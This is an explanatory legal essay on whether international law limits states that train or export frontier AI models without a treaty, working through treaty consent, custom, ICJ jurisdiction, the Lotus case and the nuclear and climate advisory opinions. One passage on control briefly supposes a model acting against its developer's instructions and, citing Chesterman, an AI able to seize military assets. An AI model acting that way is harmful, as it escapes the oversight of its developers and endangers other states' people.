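# Legal limits on states developing or exporting frontier AI without treaty consent

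## How international law comes to bind a state

International law is the body of rules that bind states in their dealings with one another. No world legislature enacts it and no court has automatic authority over every state, so most of its rules rest on what states have agreed to or accepted. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a new subject for this law. A few states host the companies that build these models, and other governments may want to stop the work or share in it. A state that has signed no treaty restricting AI may still face limits, but they must come from another source of law.

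### Training, exporting and withholding a model

A frontier model is produced by a training run, a computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The run requires advanced chips, and a country without sufficiently powerful ones cannot train competitive models, as the law student Shivam Kumar points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who holds them can run it. Export can therefore mean several things. A company can ship chips, which the buyer uses to train its own models. It can send a copy of the weights or publish them for anyone to download. Or it can keep the weights at home and sell remote access, so that foreign customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. The supplier can cut off remote access at any time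 but cannot recall a copied file.

A hypothetical case helps test the rules. State A licenses a company on its territory to train a model with 10^27 operations, and it plans to give the weights to State C. State B objects. No AI treaty binds any of them. If the company uses 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second, training takes ten million seconds, or about 116 days, which leaves State B some time to protest before the model exists.

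State B's objection combines questions that are legally separate. The first is whether State A may train the model. This concerns conduct on State A's own territory, so State B has to show why that conduct concerns it. The second is whether State A may export the weights, which also involves State C and what it will do with them. The third is whether State A may refuse to export, for example if State C asks for the weights and State A changes its mind. The answers can differ, so a state might be free to train a model but have a duty to keep it from certain recipients.

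International law by default favours a state that refuses to share its technology. Governments withhold technology through export controls, which are national rules that require a licence before goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreigners. In his post, Kumar derives the right to impose these controls from sovereignty and regards its limits under international law as modest, with trade agreements as the main one. He criticises the American chip controls and wants new international rules for them, so the claim that existing limits are modest suits his argument and needs checking against the trade cases.

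### Treaties, and states outside them

A treaty is an agreement between states that they intend to be legally binding. The rules about treaties are in a treaty, the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Its basic rule, in Article 26, is that a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its national law to justify a breach.

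International law binds a state mostly through the state's own consent, which must take a recognised form. A conference can adopt a treaty text by a two-thirds vote, but even a state that voted for the text is not bound by it until it consents to be, usually by ratification. For some treaties a signature is enough. Where ratification must still follow, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state can also join with reservations, which exclude or alter particular clauses for it, unless the treaty prohibits them or they are incompatible with its purpose. Treaties do not normally apply to past acts. If State A joined an AI treaty a year after its training run had ended, Article 28 would keep the treaty's limits from applying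 to that run, though they could well apply to what State A did with the weights after joining.

Suppose that State B and forty other states conclude a treaty that caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and State A stays out. State A's run is ten times the cap, but it does not breach the treaty. State A is a third state, meaning one that is not party to the treaty. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. According to *Article 34*, a chapter of scholarly commentary, this rule is the reverse side of the duty to keep agreements and rests on the sovereignty and independence of states.

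The form of consent depends on whether the treaty would give the third state an obligation or a right. Under Article 35, an obligation binds a third state only if the parties intend the clause to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. If the forty-one states meant to give every country a right of access to their safety research, Article 36 would presume State A's assent unless something indicated the contrary, but State A would have to meet the treaty's conditions for access. If the parties had meant the right to be irrevocable, they could not later withdraw it without State A's consent.

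According to the commentary, the third-state rule is not absolute. Under Article 38 of the Convention, a treaty's rule can still bind non-parties as customary law. Members of the United Nations have also agreed in advance, through its Charter, to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions.

### Customary international law

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules formed by general state practice that states accept as law. The usual guide to identifying these rules is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The guide is authoritative but is not law, and the United Nations' index page for the project, *Identification of customary international law* (2018), records no treaty based on the Commission's drafts.

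A customary rule requires both state practice and acceptance of that practice as law, and a lawyer has to prove each separately. Practice covers what states do through their governments, legislatures and courts, including what they say and, in certain circumstances, what they refrain from doing. It must be sufficiently widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any minimum period. Acceptance as law, or *opinio juris*, means that states follow the practice from a sense of legal right or obligation, not merely out of habit. Evidence of this can come from public statements, diplomatic letters, government legal opinions, treaty clauses or national judgments.

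Because both elements are needed, State B could not establish a rule against training frontier models just by pointing out that most states have never trained one. A state that abstains because it lacks chips or money is not following a legal rule. State B would need evidence that governments hold back, or condemn those that do not, because they believe the law requires restraint.

Silence can also work against State B. Under the Commission's conclusions, a failure to react over time may serve as evidence that states accept a practice as lawful, provided that they were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Years of openly announced training runs without protest would help State A, but secret runs would not, since nobody could have objected to them. State B's protest thus has some legal value even if State A ignores it.

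Only the practice of states, and in certain cases of international organisations, counts towards customary international law; the conduct of companies does not. In the example, the relevant act is State A's licence. Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, sees this focus on states as a basic weakness, because a handful of corporations hold much of the power over AI and some governments lack the expertise or resources to control them. This is a serious objection to the law's effectiveness, but it does little to help State A, which knows about the training run and has authorised it.

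Consent plays a much weaker part in custom than in treaties. According to the Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, customary rules bind all states, so a government that never signed or said anything is not exempt. The Commission treats the persistent objector as an exceptional case. A state escapes a customary rule only if it objected while the rule was still forming, stated the objection clearly, made it known to other states and has maintained it since. Since a rule needs no minimum time to form, a state that wants to keep its freedom to train frontier models would be unwise to delay its objection. Particular custom applies only among a limited number of states that accept it among themselves, and a few AI-producing states could in principle develop their own rule this way.

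A treaty rule can coincide with customary law in three ways. The treaty may write down an existing custom, complete one that was emerging, or give rise to a new general practice that states come to accept as law. The cap of 10^26 operations could in time bind State A in the third way, unless State A had objected throughout. The cap's repetition in many treaties may indicate a custom, but does not necessarily do so. United Nations General Assembly resolutions cannot create a customary rule by themselves, though they may provide evidence of one.

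### General principles and peremptory rules

The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the treaty under which the United Nations' main court works, lists general principles of law, along with treaties and custom, among the sources the judges apply. Lawyers find these principles largely by comparing national legal systems. Examples include the duty to act in good faith and the duty to repair an injury caused unlawfully. A state does not sign general principles, and it consents to them by little more than recognizing similar ideas in its own law. The principles are also too broad to help State B much on their own, since the duty of good faith does not specify how many operations are too many. They mainly fill gaps and shape how other rules apply.

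Peremptory rules, or *jus cogens*, rank above other rules of international law because states cannot contract out of them. They include the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory rule at the time it is concluded. A rule becomes peremptory when the international community of states as a whole accepts that it permits no exceptions, so one government's refusal cannot block it. The International Law Commission left aside the question of persistent objection to peremptory rules in its 2018 conclusions, but concluded in 2022 that such objection has no effect against them. No recognised peremptory rule prohibits training an AI model as such, but an agreement between two states to transfer a model's weights for use in a genocide they had planned together would be void.

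If none of these sources prohibits the conduct, State A will rely on the presumption of freedom. This is the view, drawn from the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid.

### Rules without a court

Even with a good legal argument, State B may find no court to hear it. Every member of the United Nations has access to the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, but the Court has jurisdiction over a dispute only if the states involved have consented. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), which Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Lithuania, Japan and Botswana produced for other governments, explains the difference between access and jurisdiction.

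A state can consent to the Court's jurisdiction before or after a dispute arises. Beforehand, it may file a declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in relation to any other state that has accepted the same obligation, or join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. Once a dispute exists, the two states may refer it to the Court by special agreement, or one may accept jurisdiction after the other has filed a case against it.

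Declarations accepting the "compulsory" jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice are voluntary. According to Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*, 75 states have made one, including Iceland, which filed in February 2026. That is fewer than two in five of the United Nations' 193 members. Many declarations also contain exceptions, which the United Nations reproduces in full in *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. Canada excludes questions that international law leaves exclusively to Canadian jurisdiction, and Australia excludes disputes with a state that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before filing. If State A's declaration included the Australian exception, State B could not accept the Court's jurisdiction and sue State A a week later.

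Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States accepted it in August 1946 and gave notice of termination in October 1985. The Republic of China filed a declaration accepting it in October 1946, but in December 1972 the People's Republic told the UN Secretary-General that it did not recognise that declaration. Either country can still come before the Court under a clause in a particular treaty, which has been the basis for most cases involving the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025). That route is unavailable for a dispute about training a model if no treaty with such a clause covers it.

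International law covers who owns an island, but no judge can currently apply it to a dispute between Vanuatu and France over two uninhabited Pacific islands. Vanuatu asked the International Court of Justice to settle its claim on 1 September 2026. Neither country accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so Vanuatu used Article 38(5) of the Rules of Court, as *Islands Held in Trust* (Awsaf, 2026) explains. Under that procedure, the Court sends the claim to the other government and waits for its consent. The Court said it would take no action unless France consented, according to Reuters' *Vanuatu tries to take island dispute with France to UN’s top court*.

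Where the Court does have jurisdiction, it can order provisional measures to prevent imminent and irreparable damage while a case is pending. In the example, it might order State A to hold back the weights. The Court's final judgments bind the parties and cannot be appealed. If the losing state does not comply, the other state can turn to the Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

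The Court also gives advisory opinions on legal questions from the General Assembly, the Security Council and other authorised United Nations bodies. A state cannot request one on its own, but the Court does not need any state's consent to give one. State B could therefore try to persuade the General Assembly, where State A has no veto, to ask whether international law limits frontier training. The opinion would not bind State A, although many governments treat the Court's opinions as authoritative. If the judges found that a customary duty already existed, the custom itself would bind State A, whether or not it accepted the opinion.

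## The Lotus judgment and the nuclear weapons opinion

The presumption of freedom comes from a case about a shipping accident. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided the case in September 1927. Governments have since relied on one passage of the judgment in larger disputes, including the one over nuclear weapons. State A would rely on it too, and how far it could depends on what the judges decided and what later readers added.

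### The collision and the prosecution

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* a few miles off Lesbos. The collier broke in two and sank. Eight Turkish nationals died and ten people survived. The *Lotus* went on to Constantinople, where the police arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and Hassan Bey, the captain of the Turkish ship. A Turkish court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds for manslaughter, and gave Hassan Bey a slightly heavier sentence.

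France protested that only French courts could try an officer for his conduct on a French ship. Jurisdiction was a sensitive subject because foreign consular courts had long tried foreigners in Turkey under privileges called capitulations. The Western powers had only given these up in the Treaty of Lausanne of 1923. In his dissent, Judge Weiss described the new Turkey as the equal of other nations, subject to no sovereign except international law. A convention concluded on the same day as the treaty left questions of jurisdiction to "the principles of international law" without listing them. The two governments agreed to ask the Court whether Turkey had violated any of these principles.

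France argued that Turkey had to show a rule giving its courts jurisdiction over Demons, while Turkey argued that it had jurisdiction unless France could show a rule against it. The Court agreed with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, as expressed in treaties or in usages they generally accept as law, and concluded: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

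The judges split six to six, and President Max Huber's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. They disagreed less about jurisdiction over collisions at sea than the even split implies, because one of the six dissenters, Judge Moore, objected only to the link between the prosecution and an article of the Turkish penal code that covered foreigners who harmed Turks abroad.

### What the Court decided about jurisdiction

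The famous passage introduces a discussion of where a state may use its power. According to the Court, the foremost restriction on a state is that it may not exercise power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. On its own territory, a state has wide discretion to apply its laws to events elsewhere unless a rule prohibits it. Turkey had this discretion because it had arrested and tried Demons on its own territory.

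The Court relied on more than the absence of a ban. It treated a ship on the high seas like the territory of the state whose flag it flies. The alleged negligence took place on the *Lotus*, but the deaths happened on the *Boz-Kourt*, so Turkey could regard the offence as committed on Turkish territory. France and Turkey each had jurisdiction over the whole incident. The Court also searched treaties, earlier cases and legal scholarship for a rule against the prosecution. It thought this search necessary on either side's theory, because France would first have had to prove that states accepted a general ban with exceptions.

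France argued, among other evidence, that courts outside the flag state had rarely held criminal trials over collisions. The Court found that this showed only that states had often abstained from prosecuting, not that they had felt a duty to abstain.

States later reversed the result by treaty. Under Article 97 of the 1982 *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, only the flag state or the accused person's own state may prosecute over a collision on the high seas. The judgment's general passage survived this change. Wani (2026), in *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*, a Japanese re-examination of the judgment, describes its famous principle as "residual", meaning that where international law neither prohibits nor permits an act, each state decides as a sovereign.

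Judge Loder, the Court's former president, rejected this principle in his dissent. He thought it contrary to the spirit of international law to permit everything that no treaty or custom prohibited. In his view, a state's criminal law could not reach what a foreigner did abroad, and this limit followed directly from the independence of states, without needing support from custom. Both sides of the case could therefore appeal to independence, since Turkey's freedom to prosecute reduced France's authority over its own ship. A presumption in favour of independence does not settle which state's independence should prevail, either in that dispute or in one where State A claims the freedom to train a model and State B claims freedom from the consequences.

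If the model caused deaths in State B, the narrower holding of the 1927 judgment would support State B in prosecuting the engineers responsible, provided that its police arrested them on its own territory. State B could not send police to the data centre in State A to stop the training run, so its courts could only punish people after the harm.

### From ships to armaments

The International Court of Justice extended the presumption to weapons in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, which had supported armed rebels against the Nicaraguan government. The United States argued that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved aggressive intentions. In paragraph 269 of its 1986 judgment, the court declined to assess this charge. It held that no rules limit the level of a state's armaments except those that the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise".

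State A could argue that if no general rule limits its missiles, none limits its training runs. The analogy is reasonable for the size of an arsenal, which was the subject of the complaint before the Court. But the Court did not consider what a state may do with its arms, or whether producing them might accidentally endanger other countries.

In December 1994, the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court answered in its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Some governments objected that the word "permitted" assumed states needed authorisation. They argued that states are free to act unless someone can show a prohibition, citing the *Lotus* judgment and paragraph 269 of the Court's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. Other governments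 questioned the standing of the *Lotus* passage in modern law and replied that paragraph 269 concerned only the possession of arms.

The Court did not choose between them. The nuclear powers that took part had accepted, or at least did not dispute, that international law restricted their freedom, in particular through humanitarian law, the rules on how states may fight. The judges therefore saw no need to decide who carried the burden of proof. Citing the opinion as an endorsement of the *Lotus* principle overstates what the Court said.

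The Court's method in the nuclear weapons opinion was close to that of the 1927 Lotus judgment. All fourteen judges agreed that no treaty or custom specifically authorises nuclear weapons. Because states in practice outlaw weapons by prohibiting them, the Court found that a weapon's legality does not depend on authorisation, and it looked for a prohibition instead.

### The search for a ban on nuclear weapons

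The Court began with treaties. Some states argued that old bans on poison and poisoned weapons covered nuclear weapons, since radiation poisons people. The judges rejected this because the parties to those treaties had always understood the terms to mean weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. States had banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, each by a treaty written for that purpose. They had made many treaties about the manufacture, possession, deployment and testing of nuclear weapons, but none that generally banned their use. The Court thought these treaties might foreshadow a general ban on use but did not amount to one.

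States also disagreed about the evidence of custom. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Opponents of the weapons saw this as proof that governments felt a legal duty not to use them. The nuclear powers replied that the circumstances that might justify use had never arisen, and that under their policy of deterrence they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence. Because states were so deeply divided over what fifty years of non-use meant, the Court could not find that they accepted a ban as law.

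Judge Shi, who voted with the majority, thought the Court had given deterrence too much weight. He regarded it as a policy of certain powerful states and their allies, which the law should regulate, and he warned against adjusting the law to fit the policy. His objection has force wherever the states that have a technology also account for most of the practice concerning it. If judges gave that practice too much weight, a few governments that train frontier models could block a customary rule just by continuing to train them. But custom requires general practice, and judges can hardly call a practice general if they leave out the states with the most experience of it.

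The General Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal in a long series of resolutions, starting in 1961. The Court held that whether such a resolution is evidence of custom depends on its content, the conditions of its adoption, and whether states regard what it says as law. A series of resolutions may also show a rule emerging over time. Several of the nuclear resolutions had passed with many negative votes and abstentions, so they showed deep concern but not general acceptance of a ban. In the first resolution, the Assembly had also derived the illegality of using nuclear weapons from general rules of war. The judges inferred that the Assembly knew of no specific rule, since otherwise it could have cited one. By eleven votes to three, the Court found no comprehensive and universal ban.

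The Court held that the general principles of humanitarian law apply to all kinds of weapons, including future ones. A small minority of states and writers had doubted whether these principles covered weapons invented after they developed. The principles forbid armed forces to use weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, or to cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements, but did not have enough information to conclude that every possible use would breach them.

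The Court adopted its decisive finding by seven votes to seven, with President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote. It found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law, but that it could not conclude definitively whether use would be lawful or unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake. The seven judges who voted against this finding had different reasons. Three had also voted against the finding that no universal ban existed, while the other four had supported that finding, so the tie does not reflect an even split between supporters and opponents of the weapons.

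The finding did not make possession illegal. Some states had argued that merely holding nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat, but the Court replied that this depends on the use the holder has in mind. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a fact sheet for disarmament campaigners, reports a ruling that nuclear weapons are "generally illegal", but the Court applied similar words only to their threat or use. The editorial comment *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* (1997) looks for common ground in the points on which the judges were unanimous or nearly so.

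One of those unanimous points was a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. The Court took this duty from Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which then had 182 parties. Bedjaoui believed the duty had also become customary law. Even if he was right, the duty concerns nuclear weapons, so State B could not use it to make State A negotiate about AI.

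The Court had noted the absence of a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and supporters of a ban later wrote one. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021 and forbids its parties from developing, possessing or using the weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, so these states are third states, in the same position as State A in relation to the cap of 10^26 operations.

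### Permission or gap

When judges find no prohibition, they can treat the conduct as permitted or conclude that the law has a gap. Lawyers call a court's finding that the law gives no answer a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". In the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, the judges spoke of gaps in the law on jurisdiction, which governments were trying to fill by treaty, but held that Turkey was free to act in the meantime. Later critics have tried to separate a gap in the law from a freedom to act.

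In his 1996 declaration, Bedjaoui warned against treating the tied finding as a licence. In his view, the *Lotus* judgment belonged to a period when few international institutions existed and the law did little more than let sovereign states live side by side. Since then, states had accepted peremptory rules, obligations owed to the whole international community, and a law of cooperation. He wrote that the Permanent Court had treated the absence of a prohibition as permission, whereas the Court in 1996 did not rule either way. His account of the tied finding is persuasive, because the Court expressly declined to call nuclear self-defence lawful. It fits less easily with the Court's earlier statement that the legality of a weapon does not depend on authorisation. The declaration also expresses only Bedjaoui's own view, since no other judge signed it.

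The *Lotus* principle came up again in 2010, when the Court gave an advisory opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia. The General Assembly had asked whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". The Court treated this as a question about prohibitions, found none that applied, and advised by ten votes to four that the declaration did not violate international law. It did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to become independent. Judge Bruno Simma voted for the result but criticised the reasoning as an outdated use of *Lotus*. He argued that an act that is not prohibited is not necessarily approved, since it might be merely tolerated or international law might be deliberately neutral on it. He wanted the Court to consider these possibilities instead of treating the absence of a prohibition as accordance with international law.

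Legal scholars have made a similar point more generally: moving from "no rule forbids this" to "this is permitted" requires a further rule that tells judges how to treat silence. In *Non Liquet and the Incompleteness of International Law* (1999), written after the nuclear weapons opinion, Daniel Bodansky considered the possibility that international law has no such rule, in which case it can leave the legality of some conduct unsettled. Hertogen's *Letting Lotus Bloom* (2015) instead reads the 1927 passage in context. In the sentence before the presumption, the court described the rules as existing to regulate relations between coexisting independent communities or to achieve common aims. On this reading, a state cannot use the presumption to justify conduct that makes coexistence impossible.

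Judge Herczegh suggested that the law may have fewer gaps than either side assumes. He wrote in his 1996 declaration that where no total ban exists, general principles of law can still require or authorise conduct. He thought the principles of humanitarian law already prohibited nuclear weapons without exception. But other judges applied the same principles to the same weapons and were left uncertain.

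Defenders of the presumption reply that international law rests on consent, and a state that needed permission for everything new would be subject to rules it had never accepted. Judge Guillaume took this position in his 1996 separate opinion, concluding that states remain free to act as they intend when the law is silent. There is also a practical argument. The judges of 1927 feared that courts would often be paralysed if a state had to cite a universally accepted rule each time it exercised jurisdiction. Applied to technology, the same requirement would let any government stop a new industry by pointing out that no treaty mentions it. Judge Higgins objected to the tied finding for a separate reason. She thought the Court had in effect declared a *non liquet* when it was the judges' task to resolve the uncertainty.

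The critics have shown that the Court has not adopted the broad principle as a complete theory of international law, but not that a gap in the law makes conduct unlawful. A state incurs legal responsibility when it breaches an obligation, and where the law has a gap, there is no obligation to breach. Bedjaoui himself did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in the situation the Court left open.

### State A under both readings

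In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Simon Chesterman (2021), a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, applies the *Lotus* judgment directly to AI. He cites it for the rule that international law does not generally prohibit a state's activities unless the state has specifically consented to the prohibition. He then turns to customary law, so he does not conclude that states may do as they like. But "specifically" is too strong for customary law, which also binds states that never expressly agreed to it.

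On the permissive reading, State B has to identify a rule that forbids the training run. No treaty does, and neither does custom, since states that train frontier models do so openly and most others have not condemned the activity as illegal. The General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, resolution 78/265 of March 2024, passed without a vote and so avoids the divided support that weakened the nuclear resolutions. It encourages governments to regulate AI and calls on them not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but it does not declare training a large model unlawful. State A may therefore train the model and, unless a rule about the recipient or the likely harm applies, give the weights to State C.

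If the law has a gap, State A still commits no breach by training the model, but it cannot claim that international law permits the project. The difference would hardly matter in a lawsuit, because State B would still have to name an obligation before a court could order State A to stop. It could matter in an advisory opinion, where the judges might decline to call the training lawful, as they did with nuclear self-defence in 1996. State B could then use that refusal in negotiations.

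The choice of reading also affects State A's freedom to refuse State C the weights. Kumar complains on Völkerrechtsblog that no international rule governs how the United States rations advanced chips among other countries. A defender of the presumption would answer that the exporting state is free because there is no rule. A critic could say that the law has not approved the exclusion of poorer countries, but State C would still have no right to the weights, because a gap in the law does not create one. A government that attacks the presumption to stop State A's training run can expect others to use the same argument against its own export controls.

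### Whether a frontier model resembles a weapon

State A can argue by comparison with the nuclear opinion. The Court recognised that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation, and it considered decades of non-use and a long series of resolutions calling them illegal. If all this did not produce a general ban, State B can hardly derive one from a few years of concern about AI. On this view, states may possess powerful models, as they may possess weapons, until they agree to prohibit them.

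The comparison with nuclear weapons partly holds. Chesterman likens AI to nuclear technology because both can do great good and great harm. He proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to enforce "red lines" against weaponised or uncontainable systems. He notes that few states have nuclear weapons partly because most chose not to build them and a treaty regime verifies that choice. His proposal assumes that governments would need to create such limits for AI, which is consistent with the presumption of freedom.

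But most frontier models are not made as weapons. In 1996 the Court read the bans on poison as applying to weapons whose main effect is to poison. A model that writes software and answers medical questions has no such harmful main effect, although someone could use it to plan an attack. State B would therefore struggle to bring it under an existing weapons treaty, and State A would be wrong to treat every general-purpose model as part of its armaments under paragraph 269. State A does not need to call its model a weapon to claim the freedom to train it, because the wider presumption also covers peaceful activities.

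Another difference is that governments own nuclear arsenals, and the statement in *Nicaragua* concerned a sovereign state's armaments, whereas in the example a private company trains the model under State A's licence. Chesterman explains that a company's acts do not normally count as acts of the state unless the company exercises governmental authority, although the state must answer for its own failure to guard against harm abroad. He also contrasts AI with the genetic research that biologists agreed to restrict at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Almost all of those biologists worked at public institutions, and most of the leading ones could meet in one place. He argues that AI developers are too numerous and varied for self-restraint by the industry to be enough. The presumption protects only the independence of states, so it gives these companies no international right to train models,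 and State A could withdraw the licence without violating it.

Possession and use are also harder to separate for a frontier model than for a warhead. A warhead can remain in storage for decades, and the nuclear treaties have separate rules for manufacture, possession, deployment and testing. A developer runs a model during training and testing, before releasing it. Remote access then lets foreign customers use a model that only the company possesses. A state can also export a copy of a model and keep the original, which it cannot do with a warhead. States drafting a rule that restricts the use of frontier models but not their possession would have to decide whether an internal test counts as use.

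The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on control. The Court judged possession of nuclear weapons by the state's intended use, and deterrence assumes that a government decides whether to fire. If a model acts against its developer's instructions and damages systems in State B, there may be no intended use to judge, so a court would instead ask what State A did to prevent the damage. Chesterman considers the extreme case of an AI capable of seizing military assets. He finds that, without a treaty, customary law would require a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent the harm (due diligence) and to notify the affected countries if it occurs. He adds that in a catastrophe, notice might come too late to help them.

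## The 2025 climate opinion and the duty to prevent harm abroad

State A can rely on the presumption of freedom only where no rule applies. Even without an AI treaty, State B can cite the duty to prevent transboundary harm, a rule of customary law that requires a state to take care that activities under its control do not seriously damage other states. Courts developed this duty in disputes over factory fumes, sea mines and river pollution, and in July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied it to greenhouse gases. If the duty also covers the dangers of frontier models, State A is already under some limits.

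### From smelter fumes to a general duty

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, crossed the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate, and the tribunal issued its final *Trail Smelter* award in 1941. It held that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes fumes to injure another state's territory, if the harm is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international case on air pollution, so they relied on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. They awarded compensation and limited the smelter's emissions, but allowed it to keep operating.

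The International Court of Justice ruled more broadly in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The judges could not establish who had laid the mines, but they held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without its knowledge and it had not warned the ships. The rule helps State B because it is not limited to pollution, but it also requires State B to prove knowledge.

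In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, the Court recognised a general obligation to ensure that activities under a state's control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. It applied the duty to industry in *Pulp Mills* (2010), after Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The Court held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. It also found that Uruguay had breached a river treaty by authorising the mills without first informing the two countries' joint commission. But Argentina failed to prove harmful pollution, and the Court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill already operating.

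The standard in these environmental cases is due diligence, which requires reasonable effort in the circumstances, not a guaranteed result. If State A takes every reasonable precaution and the model still causes damage in State B, State A has not breached the duty. But a state can breach its procedural duties without proof of damage, as Uruguay did.

### What the Court decided about the climate

The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what obligations states have to protect the climate and what follows if they breach them. The Court answered on 23 July 2025 with its fifth unanimous advisory opinion in almost eighty years, according to the American Society of International Law. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, calls this one authoritative guidance on how existing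 obligations apply. The Court said it was identifying existing law and could not anticipate future legislation.

The International Court of Justice held that a risk of significant harm can arise from the cumulative effect of many acts by states and private actors, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share. An activity that is insignificant in isolation can still trigger the duty to prevent harm abroad. The Court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm, such as fumes drifting over a border, and excludes climate change because all countries cause it together.

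State A therefore could not defend its training run just by pointing out that other countries train similar models. But the risks from separate models do not add up like greenhouse gases, which mix in one atmosphere where scientists can measure the total. If State B fears that competition is leading all developers to neglect safety testing, it would need evidence of how State A's run increases that danger.

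The International Court of Justice measured risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity. A state must take more care as either increases. Under this test, a small chance of a catastrophe could count as a significant risk. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on the prevention of transboundary harm expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm in their definition of risk.

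Scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay. The International Court of Justice adopted an earlier finding by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". States must also actively seek the information they need to assess a risk. A government that lacks the resources to do this may have an excuse, but one that licenses frontier training would find it hard to claim that it lacks them.

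For climate change, the Court called the standard of due diligence "stringent" and required heightened vigilance because it considered the risk from accumulated emissions indisputably established. State B cannot say the same of the risk from AI. It could argue that the severity of the possible harm justifies a strict standard, but it would have to make that case separately.

The International Court of Justice also said that states must regulate both public and private operators within their jurisdiction, and must monitor and enforce compliance. The conduct the Court examined included licensing and subsidising fossil fuels as well as burning them. By the same reasoning, State A would be responsible for how it regulates the company it has licensed.

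Customary duties are the same for every state, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. The International Court of Justice said that a non-party that cooperates in a way equivalent to a party may, in certain instances, be considered to fulfil its customary duties. One that does not cooperate in this way has the full burden of showing that its policies conform to custom. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* applies this to the United States, which remains bound by custom after it leaves the Paris Agreement. Foster asks whether the Court was hinting at reversing the usual burden of proof.

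This part of the opinion could give some indirect effect to the treaty that caps training runs at 10^26 operations. The International Court of Justice said that even non-binding standards can help show what due diligence requires, so State B could cite the cap as evidence of how careful governments behave. But the treaty has only forty-one parties, about a fifth of the United Nations' members, so that evidence would be much weaker than the practice under the climate treaties.

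According to *A landmark climate verdict*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, states owe the climate duties to the international community as a whole, so a country can demand compliance even if it has not suffered special damage. However, the International Court of Justice found that the "polluter pays" principle does not apply directly between states unless a treaty provides for it, so a polluting state does not always have to pay for the harm. State B would have to show both a lack of care by State A and a loss of its own.

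### The argument from precaution and the right to life

The climate opinion concerns the environment. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument combines the precautionary principle with the human right to life, and critics can dispute each of its several steps.

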